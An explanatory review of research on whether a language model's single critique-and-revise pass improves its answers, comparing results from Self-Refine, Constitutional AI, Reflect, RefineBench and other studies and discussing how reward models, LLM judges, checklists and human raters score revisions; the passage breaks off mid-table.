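# Self-revision by language models: whether one critique-and-revise pass improves answers, and whether the gain holds under other judges

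## What a critique-and-revise pass is and how its result is scored

In self-revision, a language model rewrites its own answer with no new information from outside. This usually takes the form of a single critique-and-revise pass, in which the model writes a first answer (the draft), describes what is wrong with the draft or could be better (the critique), and then writes the answer again. The pass needs no training and no tools. Ordinary users ask for something like it too. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that about a tenth of the ChatGPT queries they counted were requests for some kind of refinement. Researchers usually report the outcome as a score, and the revised answer often scores higher than the draft, but what a higher score means depends on who or what gave it.

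The method grew out of work with human feedback. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (*Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, 2022) wrote comments on 100 model-written summaries of Reddit posts, had a model use the comments to rewrite the summaries, and trained a model on the best rewrites. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained models to write the critiques, mainly to help human evaluators notice more faults. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) had a model criticise and revise its own harmful answers under a short list of written principles, and used the revisions as training data. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (*Self-Refine*, 2023) skipped the training and had one model draft, criticise and rewrite its answers as it responded. Its rewrites outscored its drafts on most of seven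 tasks.

### The procedure and its variants

In the notation of Madaan and colleagues, a pass is three calls to one model M about a question x:

- draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- critique: fb₀ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y₀)
- revised answer: y₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀)

The three p's are prompts, and ‖ joins texts end to end. The same model handles every call, and only its input text changes. Self-Refine can repeat the last two calls for up to four rounds, while a single pass ends at y₁.

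The prompts determine which faults the model looks for. Self-Refine's examples steer it towards critiques that propose a concrete action and point to particular phrases. In Constitutional AI, the model is asked to identify specific ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and then to rewrite the answer without that content. The model sometimes wrote another critique instead of a revision, which Bai and colleagues dealt with by adding worked examples to the prompt.

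In an invented example, someone asks whether water boils at a lower temperature at sea level or on a high mountain, and what that means for cooking pasta. The model's draft reads, "On a high mountain. The air pressure is lower there, so water boils below 100 °C." Its critique reads, "The answer never explains what this means for pasta." Its revision reads, "Great question! Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. This happens because the air pressure is lower there, so water boils below 100 °C. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook. Cooking at altitude can be a rewarding challenge, and many factors can affect the final result. Always read the packet carefully and adjust to your own taste." The revision fixes the omission in six words, but it is nearly four times as long as the draft, and most of the added text is padding.

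The written critique is optional. Saunders and colleagues call a rewrite that uses a critique "conditional refinement" and a rewrite from the question and draft alone "direct refinement". In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) skipped the critique for logic puzzles and word games but included it for harder reasoning questions, where it might reveal specific gaps.

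In another variant, the model first decides whether to revise. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model grades its draft from 1 to 5 against each of several written principles and revises only if at least one grade is below 3. This saves computation and protects good drafts that a needless revision could spoil. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the grades with a single decision, KEEP or REVISE. Saunders and colleagues instead had the model always rewrite, then used its own estimates of how likely each version was to contain a flaw to choose between them.

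When a model may keep its draft instead of revising it, the score over all prompts can differ greatly from the score over revised answers alone, because a kept draft can only tie with itself. When Bell and colleagues prompted untrained models to keep or revise their drafts, the share of answers revised ranged from 21% to 99% across models.

### What falls outside self-revision

Researchers use "self-correction" for a much wider range of methods than self-revision. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) introduced the narrower term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without external or human feedback, which is the same thing as self-revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) sorts methods into intrinsic correction, correction with external resources, and correction learned through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

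In guided revision, the model receives outside instructions on what to fix. The guided setting of RefineBench, for example, gives the model the list of requirements that its previous answer failed to meet. This tests whether a model can carry out a correction, whereas self-revision also requires it to find the fault. Experimenters can give guidance without noticing. If they use the correct answers to decide which drafts the model should revise, the request to revise indicates that the draft is wrong. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call such set-ups unrealistic because a real user has no answer key.

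Search engines and code interpreters give the model new information. Kamoi and colleagues argue that for a fair comparison, a model that may search while revising should also have been able to search while drafting, because otherwise the search may account for the whole gain. The same reasoning applies to instructions. In Constitutional AI, the model first sees the principles in the critique request, so any improvement combines the benefit of revising with the benefit of seeing the principles. Reflect avoids this by showing the model the principles before it drafts.

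Many models now reason at length before they answer and may catch errors as they go. This reasoning, including any corrections, counts as part of writing the draft. The boundary between drafting and revising can be unclear. For example, models with Reflect-Reasoning training write a draft, a critique and a final answer in one continuous output.

Scheurer et al. and Bai et al. each trained models on revised answers and then tested what the trained models wrote. A good result on such a test shows that the revisions were useful training data, but not how often a revision was better than its own draft.

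### The scorers

A reward model is a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. It takes a question and one answer and returns a single number, without explanation, that estimates how strongly raters like those behind the training data would favour the answer. The score depends on what those raters were choosing for. When Bai and colleagues scored the same revisions with a harmlessness model and a helpfulness model, the harmlessness score rose and the helpfulness score fell. They also warn that such scores become less well calibrated at high values, the range a successful revision reaches.

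An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate. It may read one answer and return a grade, say from 1 to 10. The grade measures how well the answer fits the judge's instructions, as that judge applies them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single grades may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. A draft and its revision share most of their content, so they may get the same grade even when there is a real difference between them.

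The judge can instead read both answers and name the better one or declare a tie. This can register smaller differences, but the verdict can also depend on things that have little to do with quality, such as an answer's position, its length (length bias), or whether the judge or a closely related model wrote it (self-preference). The judge may also be unable to tell which answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Newer judges do much better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels record objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label 96% of the time, and the older GPT-4o 67%.

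A checklist assesses an answer through yes-or-no questions written for a specific task. RefineBench has 1,000 problems with about ten checklist questions each, and GPT-4.1 marks every question. Where no official checklist existed, language models drafted one from a reference answer and the researchers corrected it. Experts with doctorates then examined 854 of the checklist questions and judged 96% of them appropriate. A checklist shows which requirements an answer meets, but it misses anything its writers left out, and the language model marking the answer can make mistakes.

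An answer key checks only whether the final answer matches a known correct one, so a revision gets no credit for being longer, more appealing or more clearly explained. This works only for questions with a settled answer. Stav and colleagues also count how often a wrong draft becomes correct (a recovery) and how often a correct draft becomes wrong (a harmful flip). Accuracy after revision equals accuracy before it, plus the share of recoveries, minus the share of harmful flips, so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change.

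People can rate answers too, usually by choosing between two without knowing which is the revision. Typical instructions, such as those in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), offer A, B or a tie and tell raters to ignore length. The ratings depend on who the raters are and what instructions they get, and raters can overlook faults. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, people found something to criticise in 54% of model-written summaries on their own and in 78% when shown model-written critiques. Some of that rise might have come from people accepting bad criticisms, so the study included summaries with a deliberate hidden flaw. People found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. Raters also disagree with one another. When Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to check the judge they used for Reflect-Reasoning, agreement among the raters ranged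 from 52% to 73%.

### Win rates, ties and the order of answers

When a judge or rater chooses between two answers, the win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the revised one. The treatment of ties can change this figure substantially. Suppose 100 comparisons yield 50 wins for the revision, 30 ties and 20 losses. The win rate is 50% if ties count as no win, 65% if each tie counts as half a win (the rule Scheurer and colleagues used), and 71% (50 out of 70) if ties are excluded.

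The order of the two answers also matters. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar GPT-3.5 answers, then swapped their order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%, and most of the judges favoured whichever answer came first. Several newer judges have the same weakness. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges without allowing ties. Swapping two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Moving the source article from below the summaries to above them switched the favoured position for three of the four.

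Position bias is hard to correct with a fixed adjustment for each judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong bias towards the second answer when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries, but Norman and colleagues measured only a small position effect for the same model on chat answers. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, as a draft and a light revision often are.

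Suppose an experimenter always shows the draft first, and the judge picks the second answer on 40 of 100 pairs regardless of content. If the other 60 split evenly, the revision wins 70% of the time without being any better. The usual safeguard is to judge each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, and treated inconsistent verdicts as a tie. Randomizing the order also works over a large sample. Repeating the judgment in the same order doesn't help, because a biased judge can be consistent. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their verdicts and still leaned heavily towards one position. Swapping the order also doesn't correct a bias towards longer answers, since it doesn't change their length.

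### One revision under six scorers

The pasta answer could plausibly receive the following verdicts, all of them invented.

| Scorer | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| LLM judge, grade out of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| LLM judge, choice in both orders | loses | wins |
| Checklist: mountain, air pressure, pasta takes longer | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Answer key: "mountain" | correct | correct |
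| Five human raters | 2 prefer it | 3 prefer it |

All six verdicts are defensible. The key covers only the choice of mountain over sea level, which the draft already had right. The checklist gives credit for the sentence about pasta but has no item that penalises padding. If it also included "uses at most three sentences", both versions would score 3 of 4. The two raters who chose the draft may have disliked the revision's padding more than the draft's lack of a sentence about pasta.

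The reward model's gain of 1.3 is the hardest to interpret. A third answer could add only the sentence "Pasta therefore takes longer to cook" to the draft. If the reward model scored that version 1.9, then 0.8 of the gain would come from the repair and 0.5 from the greeting, the fuller phrasing and the padding. An experiment that scores only the draft and the full revision can't show this split. A language model used as the judge may also make the same factual errors as the writer and reward a confident mistake. Evidence on self-revision therefore has to show how much of a score gain comes from a better answer.

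## Experiments scored by reward models and LLM judges

The simplest way to evaluate a critique-and-revise pass is to have a reward model or an LLM judge score both the draft and the revision. Self-Refine, Constitutional AI, Reflect and a baseline in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* all include this comparison, and the revision usually scored higher. The gains ranged from none on school mathematics to a three-to-one preference for the revision in dialogue. They varied partly because the tasks differed and partly because the researchers calculated the scores differently.

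### Gains by task

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models of the time and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. In the table, the first number in each pair is the draft's score and the second is the final answer's score after up to four rounds of revision.

| Task (number of items) | Measure, in % | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
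| Replying in a dialogue (372) | comparisons won | 36.4 / 63.6 | 40.1 / 59.9 | 25.4 / 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment (1,000) | comparisons won | 8.8 / 30.4 | 11.4 / 43.2 | 3.8 / 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym (250) | comparisons won | 41.6 / 56.4 | 27.2 / 37.2 | 30.4 / 56.0 |
| Making code readable (300) | variables with sensible names | 37.4 / 51.3 | 27.7 / 63.1 | 27.4 / 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20–30 set concepts (200) | concepts covered | 28.0 / 37.0 | 44.0 / 67.0 | 15.0 / 45.0 |
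| Making code faster (1,000) | programs optimised | 14.8 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 27.5 | 27.3 / 36.0 |
| School mathematics (1,319) | correct answers | 64.1 / 64.1 | 74.8 / 75.0 | 92.9 / 93.1 |

The last three rows use automatic task metrics. The other scores come from GPT-4, which chose between answers in the first three tasks and checked variable names in the fourth. (An appendix instead names text-davinci-003 as the judge for dialogue. That is the model in the GPT-3.5 column, so it may have judged its own replies.) The readability row isn't really self-revision, because the model revised existing programs from a programming-competition dataset instead of its own drafts.

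The scores in the first three rows are shares of comparisons won, rather than quality ratings. For GPT-4's dialogue replies, the judge preferred the final reply in 74.6% of comparisons and the draft in 25.4%, and the reported gain of 49.2 is the difference between those shares. A revision no better than its draft would still win about half the time, so the win rate is 24.6 points above an even split. In sentiment reversal with GPT-4 as the writer, 60% of comparisons were ties, the final answer won 36.2% and the draft won 3.8%. That makes a win rate of 66% if each tie counts as half a win, and about 90% if ties are excluded. If the gains for all three tasks were measured as the win rate minus 50%, with ties as half a win, they would halve, and the average gain over the whole table would fall from about 19 points to about 13.

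Madaan and colleagues also compared the drafts and final answers themselves, blind, on 150 examples for each of these three tasks. They preferred the final answer to the draft by 75% to 21% in sentiment reversal, 45% to 12% for acronyms and 48% to 20% in dialogue, and called the rest ties. The judge had also preferred the final answers on all three tasks. Madaan and colleagues may have recognized the final answers, though, because they had designed the method and its final replies were generally more elaborate than the drafts.

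Revision changed almost nothing on mathematics, because ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good for 94% of the problems. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) generalizes from these results that gains are substantial on preference-based tasks and modest on reasoning. But scores also rose by 9 to 30 points on the set-concepts task, which has an objective metric. A model can notice a missing required word in a sentence much more easily than a wrong step in a plausible calculation. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on whether the model can find the fault, however the answers are scored.

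The baseline in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* is closer to a single pass. The researchers asked five Llama chat models to revise their own answers once, without first writing a critique. The 2,500 test prompts covered chat, news summaries, question answering, mathematics and programming. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10 and also compared each revision with its draft, with instructions to ignore length. The win rate below counts a tie as half a win.

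| Writer | Draft grade | Revision grade | Gain | Win rate of revision, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.84 | 5.34 | 0.50 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.21 | 6.09 | 0.88 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.93 | 5.59 | 0.66 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.44 | 6.08 | 0.64 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.82 | 6.78 | 0.96 | 87.5 |
| All five | 5.25 | 5.98 | 0.73 | 72.6 |

The win rates look more impressive than the grades because they measure only how often the revision is better, not by how much. Llama 3 70B's revisions had a win rate of 87.5% but raised the average grade by less than one point out of ten. The two measures can also rank models differently. Llama 2 13B gained more in grade than Llama 3 8B, but its revisions won slightly less often.

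Grades rose for every type of task, most for summaries (0.94 points) and least for mathematics (0.59). GPT-4 was also given the correct answers when it graded mathematics, which should make those grades harder to raise with confident prose. The revisions were also more accurate than the drafts on all ten benchmarks that the researchers checked with answer keys or program tests. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 54% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 28% to 30% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The higher grades on reasoning tasks therefore probably reflect better answers, at least in part. Grades for dialogue and summaries rose by more, but the researchers had no comparable check on them.

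### The first revision and later ones

Self-Refine's main results cover up to four rounds of revision, so a single pass accounts for only part of the gain. Averaged over the three models, the share of programs optimised rose from 22.0% to 27.0% after one revision and to 28.8% after three. When the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 required concepts, coverage of those concepts rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one revision and to 49.7% after three. The first revision thus produced about three-quarters of the gain in program optimisation and just over half in concept coverage, where later rounds had more left to fix.

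The sentiment scores by round rise from 33.9 to 34.9 after one revision and to 36.8 after three. But the drafts in the main results average only 8.0, so the two sets of figures can't be measuring the same thing. Self-Refine therefore gives no clear estimate of how much one pass adds on the tasks where a judge chose between answers.

Repeated revision also lets the model choose among its revisions. In the dialogue task, the model rated each of up to three revisions and submitted the one with the highest rating, even if it had rated the draft higher. The judge therefore compared the draft with the highest-rated revision, which may not have been the first.

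Other work also suggests that the first revision produces most of the improvement. In Constitutional AI, harmlessness scores kept rising with each revision, but when Bai and colleagues read the answers, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harmful content and later improvements were less obvious. Bell and colleagues adapted Self-Refine to a set of written principles and had a judge rate how well answers followed each one. The share of ratings low enough to count as violations fell from 7.7% for the drafts to 1.8% after one cycle and 1.4% after the full process. The full process used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as one cycle.

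A judge that scores only improvement or decline may also miss unnecessary changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash compares an original text with its first and tenth revisions and rates them on six qualities, including conciseness, preservation of meaning and unnecessary change. However, the originals are published conference abstracts, so the experiment tests the editing of existing texts rather than self-revision.

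### What the written critique contributes

Madaan and colleagues tested whether the content of the critique matters. In one condition, they replaced the specific critiques with generic ones, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". In another, they removed the critiques and let the model keep revising.

| Task and writer | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
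| Reversing sentiment, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing an acronym, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Making code faster, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |

The effect is large only for sentiment. The differences in the last row are too small for a firm conclusion, because each score has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. In a separate test of a single revision on code optimisation, the model optimised 9.7% of programs at the first attempt, 10.1% after one revision without a critique and 15.3% after one with a critique.

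Bai and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They used one harmlessness reward model to score revisions written with and without a critique. Critiques improved the scores of small models but made hardly any difference for large ones. This may be because the revision request already listed the kinds of content to remove, which left little for a critique to add. When the request is only to make a program faster, a critique can supply the method.

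The Llama models, too, improved without writing a critique. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on literary translation in seven language pairs. They found that a simple, general request to refine the translation worked better than having the model evaluate it first. Human raters saw gains mainly in fluency, style and terminology, and less consistently in faithfulness to the original.

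A revision can score higher even when the critique is wrong. The largest model in Constitutional AI often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 successes and 35 failures from code optimisation and mathematics. In a third of the successes, the revision fixed the problem even though the critique was partly wrong. The critique was at fault in nearly all the failures. It contained an unsuitable fix in 61% of them and gave the wrong location for the error in 33%. In the other 6%, the model carried out a good critique badly.

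Those figures come from models that could follow the procedure. Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, struggled to write critiques in the required format. Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied the critique, the model often repeated its draft or made up a conversation instead of revising.

### Scores for following written principles

Of these experiments, only Constitutional AI used reward models. Its drafts left a lot of room for improvement, because the prompts came from people trying to provoke harmful answers and the model that wrote the drafts had been trained on human feedback to be helpful but not harmless. In one example, the draft recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, while the revision calls this an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Changes like this help explain why harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell. A third reward model, trained on human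 comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness, also scored the revisions higher. The overall gain therefore depended on how that model weighted the two goals.

Bai and colleagues also suspected that the combined reward model favoured evasive answers, because the people who provided its training data had picked the more harmless of two answers. If so, a flat refusal could have scored as well as a thoughtful explanation. The scores alone could not rule out this bias as the source of the gain, but it probably wasn't, because the researchers read the revisions and found that they were rarely evasive.

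Bell and colleagues had an LLM judge rate Reflect's responses on each principle separately. Reflect revises a draft only if the model's own rating of it falls below 3 on any principle. In one example, a user asked where to buy a gun for protection. The model gave its draft a 2 for considering all perspectives and at least a 3 on every other principle. The revision added a passage on how attitudes to guns differ between communities.

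The main test used three models and 500 prompts from each of two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Bell and colleagues wrote twelve principles for the first and ten for the second, choosing demands that the models' developers were unlikely to have trained for, such as avoiding anthropocentrism or mentioning major events in US history. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on every principle, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. In a check with 50 people, the judge agreed with human raters on what counted as a violation 89% of the time for one set of principles and 81% for the other. The human raters agreed with one another 85% and 80% of the time.

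| Prompts | Model | Average rating: draft → final | Violations: draft → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.55 → 4.65 | 7.7% → 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.90 → 4.16 | 47.3% → 13.3% |
| SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B | 4.59 → 4.63 | 4.0% → 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.22 → 4.60 | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.94 → 4.41 | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B | 3.96 → 4.18 | 13.8% → 7.7% |

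In the first row, violations fell by more than half while the average rating rose by only a tenth of a point. The average covers all twelve principles, and the drafts already followed most of them. If a revision raises one of the twelve ratings from 2 to 4 and leaves the rest alone, the answer's average rises by 0.17. The violation rate is more useful for anyone concerned with rare failures.

These ratings measure how well an answer follows the principles, not whether people would prefer it overall. In one conversation, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to take notes during lectures. Its draft described the Cornell method, including what to write in the margin and in the summary at the bottom of the page. The model then gave the draft a 2 for neglecting local resources. Its revision recommended workshops at the campus learning centre and left out the instructions for the margin and summary.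 The revision follows the principle better, but a student might well prefer the draft.

Bell and colleagues also checked whether Reflect made GPT-4.1 mini less accurate. On 1,319 GSM8K problems, accuracy was 95.0% before revision and 95.1% after it, a difference of one problem. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 85.8% both times. The model scored 87.6% on MMLU without any principles in the prompt, so the small loss appeared when the principles were added, before any revision.

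### When the model revises only some answers

Reflect's "final" scores include the kept drafts, each with a change of zero, so the averages follow a simple rule:

average change over all prompts = share of answers revised × average change among revised answers

GPT-4.1 mini's average gain of 0.098 on SafeRLHF could come from revising a fifth of its answers and improving those by about 0.49 on average, or from revising four-fifths and improving them by about 0.12. A developer deciding whether to run Reflect on every prompt needs the overall average, but it is a poor measure of how much a typical revision improves on its draft.

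The average among revised answers excludes drafts in which the model found no fault. Revising those might do nothing or make them worse. Bell and colleagues found a hint of this with an easier set of principles (honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness), where only 0.27% of the draft ratings were violations. The figure was 0.20% with Reflect but 0.60% after one cycle of the adapted Self-Refine, which uses many more tokens. However, if 500 answers each received three ratings, these percentages correspond to only 4, 3 and 9 violations out of 1,500.

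The order was reversed on the twelve harder principles, where the adapted Self-Refine left 1.8% of ratings as violations after one cycle, against 3.5% for Reflect, but used about twice as many tokens. A rule that protects good drafts from revision can also let faulty ones through. Models also tended to err in the other direction when rating themselves, flagging violations that the judge did not. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues use a prompt that similarly lets models stop if nothing is left to refine.

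### What the scores leave open

These experiments provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model writing answers in the main Reflect test was GPT-4.1 mini, and none of the models in the four experiments reasons at length before drafting. The gains also show no consistent trend with capability. Within the GPT-4.1 family, Reflect raised the average rating by 0.51 for the smallest model, 0.10 for the middle one and 0.07 for the largest. Among the Llama models, the most capable gained the most. Revision can look less useful for a strong model when its drafts already score near the top of the scale. The largest GPT-4.1 model's drafts averaged 4.85 out of 5, while the most capable Llama model's averaged only 5.82 out of 10.

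The scorers also tended to assess the qualities that the revision was meant to add. In Self-Refine's dialogue task, the model's critique step rated replies on ten qualities, such as being engaging, specific and informative, and the judge chose between replies on the same ten. In Reflect, the model and the judge used the same principles. A higher score under these conditions is good evidence that a model can move its answer towards a stated goal, at least as the scorer interprets it, but weaker evidence that a user with different priorities would prefer the result.

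In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 compares a model's direct answer and its revised answer separately with the same reference answer from another model, in both orders, for 500 difficult prompts. The scores may not show a small improvement if both versions clearly lose to the reference. The feedback comes from a separate reward model, so this is guided revision. The scoring method would work equally well for self-revision, but it wouldn't remove length bias, since a longer revision could beat the reference for the same reason that it would beat the draft.

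None of these scoring methods can show why the scorer prefers a revision. Bell and colleagues thought their judge probably favoured answers that name each principle, though an answer can follow a principle without naming it. Self-Refine's final replies were more engaging than the drafts but also more elaborate, so length bias could have contributed to the preference for revisions. Self-preference could also have contributed, because GPT-4 judged many answers that it had written.

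## Controlled comparisons of what produces the gain

A revision can outscore its draft because the model found and fixed a fault, because outside feedback told it what to fix, or because it had a second attempt. To measure what feedback contributes, researchers have the same model revise the same answer with and without feedback, then score both revisions the same way. To measure the value of another attempt, they can compare the revision with fresh answers that took as much compute to produce. Relevant outside feedback improved revisions in all four experiments below that include a no-feedback control. The gain without feedback ranged from zero on hard exam problems to about two-thirds of the full gain on summaries and chat.

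### Hard problems, with and without feedback

Lee and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, on the 1,000 problems of RefineBench. The problems cover 11 domains, the largest being mathematics (32%), humanities and social science (19%), statistics (16%) and law (14%). They tested 34 models over up to five turns, where turn 1 produces the draft and turn 2 the first revision. An answer passes only if GPT-4.1 marks every item on its checklist as met. In the unaided condition, the model may stop or revise, with no separate step for writing a critique. In the guided condition, it also receives the checklist items it has not met.

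| Model | Draft passes, % | One unaided revision | Turn 5, unaided | One guided revision | Turn 5, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 81.3 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
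| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Only the change from turn 1 to turn 2 corresponds to a single pass. Without feedback, 16 of the 34 models improved on that turn, 17 got worse and one stayed the same, and the average score fell by 0.1 points. With feedback, the average score rose by 39.7 points. The largest gain without feedback was 2.1 points, by Claude Opus 4.1, and the smallest with feedback was 10.1 points, by a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Further turns without feedback added little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gained 1.2 points from its first revision and 0.6 from the next three turns together.

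Most of the unaided changes are too small to interpret one model at a time. A gain of 1.2 points is a net gain of 12 problems out of 1,000. If 50 verdicts changed at random, a net change of up to 14 in either direction would not be unusual. Comparing groups of models is more informative. Nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, improved after one unaided revision, and that group gained 1.0 point on average. Nine of the 13 models without such reasoning got worse, and that group lost 0.8 points on average. But reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference, because the ten open-weight reasoning models lost about a third of a point.

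When DeepSeek-R1 revised its drafts unaided, few of the verdicts on its work changed, and slightly more got worse than improved. Between the draft and the first revision, 42.7% of the verdicts stayed correct, 53.3% stayed incorrect, 1.4% went from incorrect to correct, and 2.6% went from correct to incorrect. These must be verdicts on single checklist items, since only 8.1% of the drafts passed in full. The model also generated 69.7% less reasoning for the revision than for the draft, and a keyword search of that reasoning found much less checking and self-correction.

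Law was a partial exception. On the 142 law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while changes in science and mathematics mostly ranged from −1.2 to +2.5. The law problems come from the California bar exam and have the longest checklists in the benchmark, averaging 13.4 items. Revising such an essay may add a legal issue that the draft missed. However, a gain of 7.8 points is only about 11 problems, and GPT-5 revised poorly in law and well in mathematics and statistics.

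The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points over five turns on RefineBench, but it improved its answers substantially on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems that it already solved reasonably well. Lee and colleagues caution that other prompts or higher limits on reasoning might also change the results. RefineBench appeared in November 2025, and the newest models it tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old, so its pass rates are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026. The 2026 experiments in this section don't fill this gap because they used much smaller models to revise.

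### How much the feedback gives away

One objection to the guided results is that the feedback reveals the marking criteria to the model. GPT-4.1 decides which checklist items to report as unmet, then marks the revision against the same items. The items can also reveal part of the answer, because most of the checklists come from reference answers. For example, a hypothetical item such as "Does the essay discuss the manufacturer's duty to warn customers?" would reveal that the essay should discuss that duty.

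In a further test that helps assess this objection, Lee and colleagues showed two models the full checklist but did not tell them which items their drafts had failed. The table gives pass rates after one revision.

| Model | Draft | No feedback | Complete checklist, no verdicts | Unmet items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 30.7 | 70.7 | 76.4 |

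For Llama, the checklist alone was at least as useful as a list of the model's failures. For Gemini, it produced 88% of the guided gain. The researchers conclude that models can fix faults but have trouble identifying them. The result also supports a narrower reading, that the models could mostly find the faults in their drafts themselves once they knew the standard, but an unaided model can't always infer that standard from the question.

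The models saw the checklist only when they revised, as with the principles in Constitutional AI, so the test can't show whether revising was necessary. A model given the checklist from the start might have passed just as often on its first attempt.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether feedback simply makes a model work harder, by limiting the possible feedback to half of the checklist items. The models dealt with the faults they were told about but made little progress on the others. If feedback mainly prompted a more thorough rewrite, the unmentioned faults should have improved too. Claude Opus 4.1's 98.4% is therefore strong evidence that it can make specific corrections, but weak evidence that it could have found the faults on its own.

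### Open-ended tasks

Revision without feedback did better in three experiments on summaries, creative writing and chat. In the earliest, reported in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had OpenAI's text-davinci-001 summarise Reddit posts and paid people to describe each summary's most important shortcoming. The same model then revised the summaries with or without these comments, and human evaluators ranked the results.

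On 500 posts, the revisions had a win rate over the drafts of 59.4% without feedback and 63.9% with it. The ranking allowed ties. If each tie counts as half a win, revising without feedback achieved about two-thirds of the gain over an even split that revising with feedback did. The 4.5-point difference between the two is uncertain because each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

The comments had a much clearer effect on what the model fixed. Revisions addressed the main shortcoming 49.6% of the time when the model was given the comment and 30.8% of the time when it wasn't. Yet this difference led to only a small rise in overall preference. People evidently liked the revisions for other reasons too, possibly including their length. In a related test, Scheurer and colleagues generated five guided revisions of each summary. The longest beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time,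 while the one the model rated highest did so only 56% of the time.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied the feedback more systematically. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, drafted answers to tasks from the WritingBench benchmark and then revised them. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback given to Qwen3-8B | Gain over draft |
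|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | 1.01 |
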